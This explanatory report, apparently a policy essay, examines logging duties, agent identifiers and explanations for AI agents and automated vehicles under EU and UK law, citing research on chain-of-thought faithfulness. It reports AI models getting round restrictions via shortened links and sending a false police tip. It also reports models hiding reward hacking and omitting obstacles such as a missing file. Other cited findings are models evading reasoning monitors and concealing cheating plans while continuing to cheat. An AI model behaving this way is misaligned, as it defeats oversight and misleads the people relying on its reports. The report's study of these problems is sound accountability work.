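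The software that runs the agent should attach the identifier, and the model should be unable to remove it. A model that uses a shortened web address to get past a restriction might also remove an identifier that prevented it from completing a form. Even if models couldn't remove them, identifiers would mostly help with accidents, because a fraudster could run an agent without one through an ordinary browser, and most websites would mistake it for a person.

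Whoever ran a universal register could also shut a small developer out of the market if banks and government websites accepted only registered agents. If each user had one permanent identifier for all their agents, websites could combine their records to track that user across sites. A better design would identify the company responsible and give each task a temporary number, which only that company could link to a user.

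Standards bodies have started on parts of this. Pustozerova and colleagues list two international standards, one from 2024 on making AI systems controllable from outside and one from 2026 on human oversight. Ecma International, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the Linux Foundation are working on protocols for communication between agents. These protocols could matter most for logging, because a message format with fields for the task number, sender and authority would let both agents record these details automatically. According to the paper, the exact content of the emerging standards is still unsettled. The AI Act's logging rules do not prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation.

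### Privacy, cost, secrecy and open models

Privacy is the most serious objection. A shuttle's log shows where the vehicle went, but an office agent's log could contain medical letters, salary negotiations and passwords. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection because, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns, attackers can often identify the people anyway. Some business customers have agreements under which a model's developer stores none of their data, and a three-year logging duty would appear to make those agreements impossible.

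Dividing the log into an outline of events and the full content would remove much of the conflict. The company could keep the outline, with times, tools, destinations and versions, for three years. It could encrypt the full content and keep it for a shorter time, unless someone reports harm, and would need a stated reason to open it. Passwords and access tokens should appear only as fingerprints, so that anyone who steals the log can't use them. Customers who don't want the developer to store anything could keep the content on their own servers.

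Deleting the content before the outline can make a later investigation harder. After 72 days, the outline would have shown that a model had sent a form to the police, but if the content had already been deleted, Anthropic would have needed the police's copy to learn that the tip was false. The company should therefore keep the content of actions that affect outsiders, such as submitted forms, sent messages and payments, for as long as it keeps the outline. The recipient already has most of that material.

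Cost is a weaker objection to keeping text records. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing an agent's 8.8 gigabytes of text would cost about 18 cents a month. With screenshots, the same agent's records would cost about $13 a month, or about $130,000 a month for a company with 10,000 such agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents, unlike human ones, can produce detailed records automatically. Protecting and searching the records costs more than storing them, so a small company with a low-risk agent should have lighter duties than a bank.

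Companies also worry about trade secrets, because a full log contains their prompts and perhaps the model's reasoning. Pustozerova and colleagues add that someone might attack a competitor's agent so that the resulting incident report reveals confidential information. They propose separating what a company must record from what it must disclose. A public report could use broad categories, while a court or investigator could see the underlying log under confidentiality rules like those in EU product liability cases.

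They also cite the EU's system for reporting aviation incidents, which makes reporting compulsory and protects the people who report from punishment. Similar protection could encourage companies to report near misses and silent failures like the false tip. It should not prevent injured people from using the original log in court, for the same reason that Britain's no-blame inspections should leave recorder data available to both sides.

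Logging rules can only partly address open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer never sees what the model does on someone else's computer, and the user can remove any logging code. A duty on whoever runs an agent commercially would cover a travel company whether it uses a downloaded model or pays for access to a developer's servers. It would not reach a criminal or a careless hobbyist. In those cases, investigators would have to start from the records of the bank, website or email service that the agent used, and might never find out who was running it.

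## Explanations as evidence of why a system acted

A log can prove that a system rejected an applicant or braked late without showing why. People use the word "explanation" for several different answers to that question. For example, the woman whose two years of parental leave a screening tool counted as unemployment might come across four explanations of her rejection.

| Explanation | Who or what produces it | What it might be in her case |
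|---|---|---|
| Coded reason in a log | The software, during the decision | "Reason 12: employment gap" |
| Reconstruction | An investigator, afterwards | The tool misread her leave and would otherwise have shortlisted her |
| Statement of reasons | The employer, at her request | An AI tool ranked applicants partly on recent experience, and a recruiter rejected the lowest 300 |
| Model's own account | The AI model | "Her skills are a weaker match for this role" |

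The code and the employer's statement could both be accurate without revealing the mistake. The reconstruction reveals it but, like the reconstruction of the Tempe crash, needs good records and someone to pay an expert. The model's account sounds most like a reason a person would give, but skills may not have affected the result.

### A reason for what happened, but not for what didn't

EU rules for driverless vehicles require the recorder to store a reason "as appropriate" with each of the 17 listed occurrences. If the shuttle's log gives "object in path" as the reason for its emergency braking, the cyclist learns very little, because the dispute is about why the shuttle did not brake more than a second earlier. The log has no entry, and therefore no reason, for braking that did not happen, and the rules do not require the recorder to store the planning data that might explain the delay.

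How far an expert can trust a coded reason depends on the software. In a program with hand-written rules, the rule that starts the braking can also record the reason code, so the code should match the actual reason. If one AI model performs the whole driving task, a separate program may have to infer the reason code from what the vehicle did. That code would be a guess, but it would look the same in the log as one recorded by the rule that started the braking.

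The rules do not entitle an injured person to the reason a system acted. Even someone who obtains the crash recorder's data may not get it, because the European Commission requires the accompanying extract to include the occurrence flags but not the reasons for them.

### Britain leaves explainability to other rules

None of the ten draft safety principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, concerns explainability. The accompanying text says that cyber resilience and explainability are "best dealt with elsewhere".

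The government had proposed this a year earlier. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* described explainability as "a core enabler of regulating AI safety". The department expected it to help both the regulator and the no-blame inspectors. But it did not promise to impose a duty, and said only that expectations for companies "may be set within the wider regulatory framework".

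Of the 61 people and organisations that answered the question about this approach, 61% agreed, 26% disagreed and 13% did not know, according to the Department for Transport's summary of responses. The question also covered two other proposed omissions, cyber resilience and the ability to drive without human monitoring, so the figures don't show how many respondents wanted a principle on explainability. Respondents who wanted one argued mainly that people need to understand why automated vehicles behave as they do in order to trust them. They also thought leaving it out could weaken ethical oversight and make fairness harder to ensure.

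The government's position is reasonable for the principles themselves. Ministers will use them to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and a vehicle can do that without explaining its decisions. But no other British rule yet requires such explanations. The Department for Transport expects the recorder to hold data on the system's state, its intended actions and the vehicle's motion. Intended actions are things like requested braking, so the data would show what the software requested but not why.

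An earlier policy paper from CDEI, a government data ethics body, linked explainability directly to accountability. But for now, the cyclist has no right under the automated vehicle rules to an explanation from anyone. The regulator can demand information from the companies once the system is running, but it doesn't have to pass on what it learns.

### What a rejected applicant can demand

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The system must be used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, including road traffic management.

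The rejected applicant would ask the employer, because the duty to explain falls on the deployer. The article entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but not to the log, the model's written reasoning or a chance to test the tool. An employer that doesn't know the tool misread her leave could give her an honest explanation that leaves out the mistake.

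The right also has little practical effect yet. The AI Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until then, an employer can argue that its tool is not legally a high-risk system.

She may already have a stronger right under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

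An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were assigned the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. For a credit score, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

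The words "actually applied" make the explanation a factual claim that could be false. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the score behind the refusal, even if it had sent CK a different one. But CK did not gain a general right to the list of scores that would have let her check the explanation herself. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally put trade secrets first.

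The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a recruiter approved all 400 of the screening tool's results in three minutes, the employer might argue that a human made the decisions. A court could reject that argument if the recruiter approved the results without really reviewing them. Whether a human decided would matter less under Article 86, which covers decisions a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output.

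Neither right helps the cyclist much. The shuttle's software is not an Annex III system, and late braking is hard to describe as a decision based on the cyclist's personal data. The customer with the £900 ticket to Alabama probably isn't entitled to an explanation either, but might be able to use the GDPR's ordinary right of access to get the instruction and the personal files that the agent used, if the company still has them.

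CK's case also shows why a right to an explanation needs a retention period. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice was still clarifying what she was owed. If a company had deleted the inputs and replaced the model in the meantime, it could describe how its system generally worked but might not be able to establish what the system had done in her case.

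### Does written reasoning reveal the cause?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Several experiments have found that this text is often unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what led to the answer. It is therefore a less reliable record of why an agent acted than it may seem.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's suggested answer. Others presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does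 not explain the omissions.

The same team trained a model in six settings where a flaw let it earn high marks for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings it mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2%.

Given these results, a model's failure to mention a hint is very weak evidence that the hint didn't cause its answer. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint caused an answer, and the model mentions the hint 25% of the time when it was the cause and never otherwise. Out of 200 such cases, the hint would be the cause in 100, and the reasoning would omit it in 75 of those and in all of the other 100. The chance that an unmentioned hint was the cause is therefore 75 in 175, or 43%, only slightly below the initial 50%. A mention is much more informative, because in this example the model mentions the hint only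 when it was the cause.

Planted hints may exaggerate the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. The researchers found this kind of unfaithful reasoning in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The true rates are probably higher, because the test detects only biases that lead to contradictory answers.

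The difficulty of the task also matters. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied tasks that models could not complete without writing out their steps, and found that the models had trouble hiding what they were doing unless they received substantial help. This is more encouraging for an agent that has to plan a complicated workaround than for one that picks the first item on a list, which takes no written reasoning.

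Asking a model to explain itself afterwards is riskier still. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, which is how people are commonly taught to add but not how it had calculated the answer.

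All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones could be better or worse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. According to the models' system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

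An ordinary log can reveal that an agent failed to report a missing file. If the agent reports that it checked all 12 invoices, but its log contains a "file not found" error for one of them, a reader can see that the report is wrong without knowing what the model was thinking. An omitted reason is harder to detect because no tool returns an error for it.

### Changing one fact and trying again

Investigators can avoid relying on the model's account by rerunning the decision. They need the saved inputs, the same versions of the model and its tools, and the same settings. They first repeat the decision unchanged, then change one fact and see whether the result changes. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested explaining credit scores in a similar way, by showing how different facts would have changed the result.

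Suppose the travel agent reasoned, before it bought the ticket to Alabama, "The user did not name a country, so I chose the most likely Birmingham." This supports the company's defence that the instruction was ambiguous. But the saved web page lists two airports called Birmingham, with the one in Alabama first. An expert suspects the agent favoured the first one listed, and reruns that step 100 times in each of three versions.

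| Version | Runs that chose Alabama |
|---|---|
| Everything as saved | 60 of 100 |
| Order of the two airports swapped | 6 of 100 |
| Wedding invitation removed | 61 of 100 |

With the airports swapped in the list, the agent chose Alabama only six times, so at least about 54 of the 60 wrong choices (90%) depended on the order. The instruction was equally ambiguous in both versions, which weakens the company's defence. The agent did not mention the order in its reasoning.

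The invitation made no detectable difference, although it contained the full address. This supports the customer's complaint that the agent ignored the invitation. But with only 100 runs of each version, a difference of up to about 14 runs could easily be due to chance, so the expert could not rule out a small effect.

Because the system's choices are partly random, the 90% figure lets the expert say that the list order very probably caused this purchase, but not that it certainly did. That should be enough for a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities, but it might not be enough for a criminal court.

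Saving the random seed helps, but a rerun may still differ from the original. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model the same request 1,000 times with randomness set to zero. They got 80 different answers because the server's calculations varied slightly with how many requests it was handling at once. After they changed how the server did those calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. Most companies would find it easier to run the test many times than to change their servers this way.

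Websites that have since changed are also hard to reproduce, because the saved copies cover only the pages the agent opened. If the agent chooses the English airport in a rerun, its next step leads to a page that nobody saved. The expert can test that one choice reliably, but testing the whole booking would require an imitation of the airline's website. Using the live site would be a mistake, because the rerun might buy another ticket. Rerunning Anthropic's Philadelphia test on the live police website could submit another false tip.

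Retired models may be the hardest limit to overcome. A travel company that rents a model cannot rerun it once the developer has withdrawn it, and a newer model from the same developer may choose differently for different reasons. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That promise does not guarantee that a claimant's expert could use them. A sensible rule would require developers to keep each released version usable for as long as the related logs are kept, and to run tests on it when a court orders it.

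The expert also has to choose which fact to change, and could easily miss the important one. An expert who had not seen the list would not think of swapping the airports. Some changes also affect more than one thing. If an expert replaced the applicant's parental leave with two years of work, the result might change either because the gap was gone or because she now had more experience. It would be better to correct only the tool's entry for those two years, from "unemployed" to "on parental leave".

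### Keep the reasoning, but do not treat it as testimony

Written reasoning is worth keeping even though it is unreliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one AI model to look for cheating by another on coding tasks. In one comparison, a monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while a monitor that saw only the actions caught 60%. An investigator with millions of entries to search would want the reasoning as well as the actions.

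An agent's written reasoning can also suggest what to test. If the agent writes that it expects another confirmation page before the final step, an expert can check whether the website used to have one. If it mentions a restriction just before working around it, the company would have difficulty claiming that the restriction never reached the model. Companies should therefore keep the reasoning for as long as they keep the content of the action that followed. Some developers give customers only a summary, so those developers would have to keep the original.

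A court should not treat this text like a witness's account of their motives. Lawyers can cross-examine a witness, who remembers the event and can be punished for lying. A model questioned about its reasoning produces new text, may be a different version from the one that acted, and has no record of the original calculation beyond the log. Fluent first-person reasoning could also persuade a jury more than it should. "I chose the most likely Birmingham" sounds like an honest mistake, even if the agent would have picked whichever airport came first.

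Treating a model's written reasoning as a confession could also make that reasoning less reliable. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to omit the plans but kept cheating. A developer that expects to lose lawsuits over what its models write has a reason to train them to write harmless reasoning, or to stop keeping the text. Courts could reduce that incentive by accepting an agent's stated reason only when its actions or a rerun support it, whichever side the reason favours.
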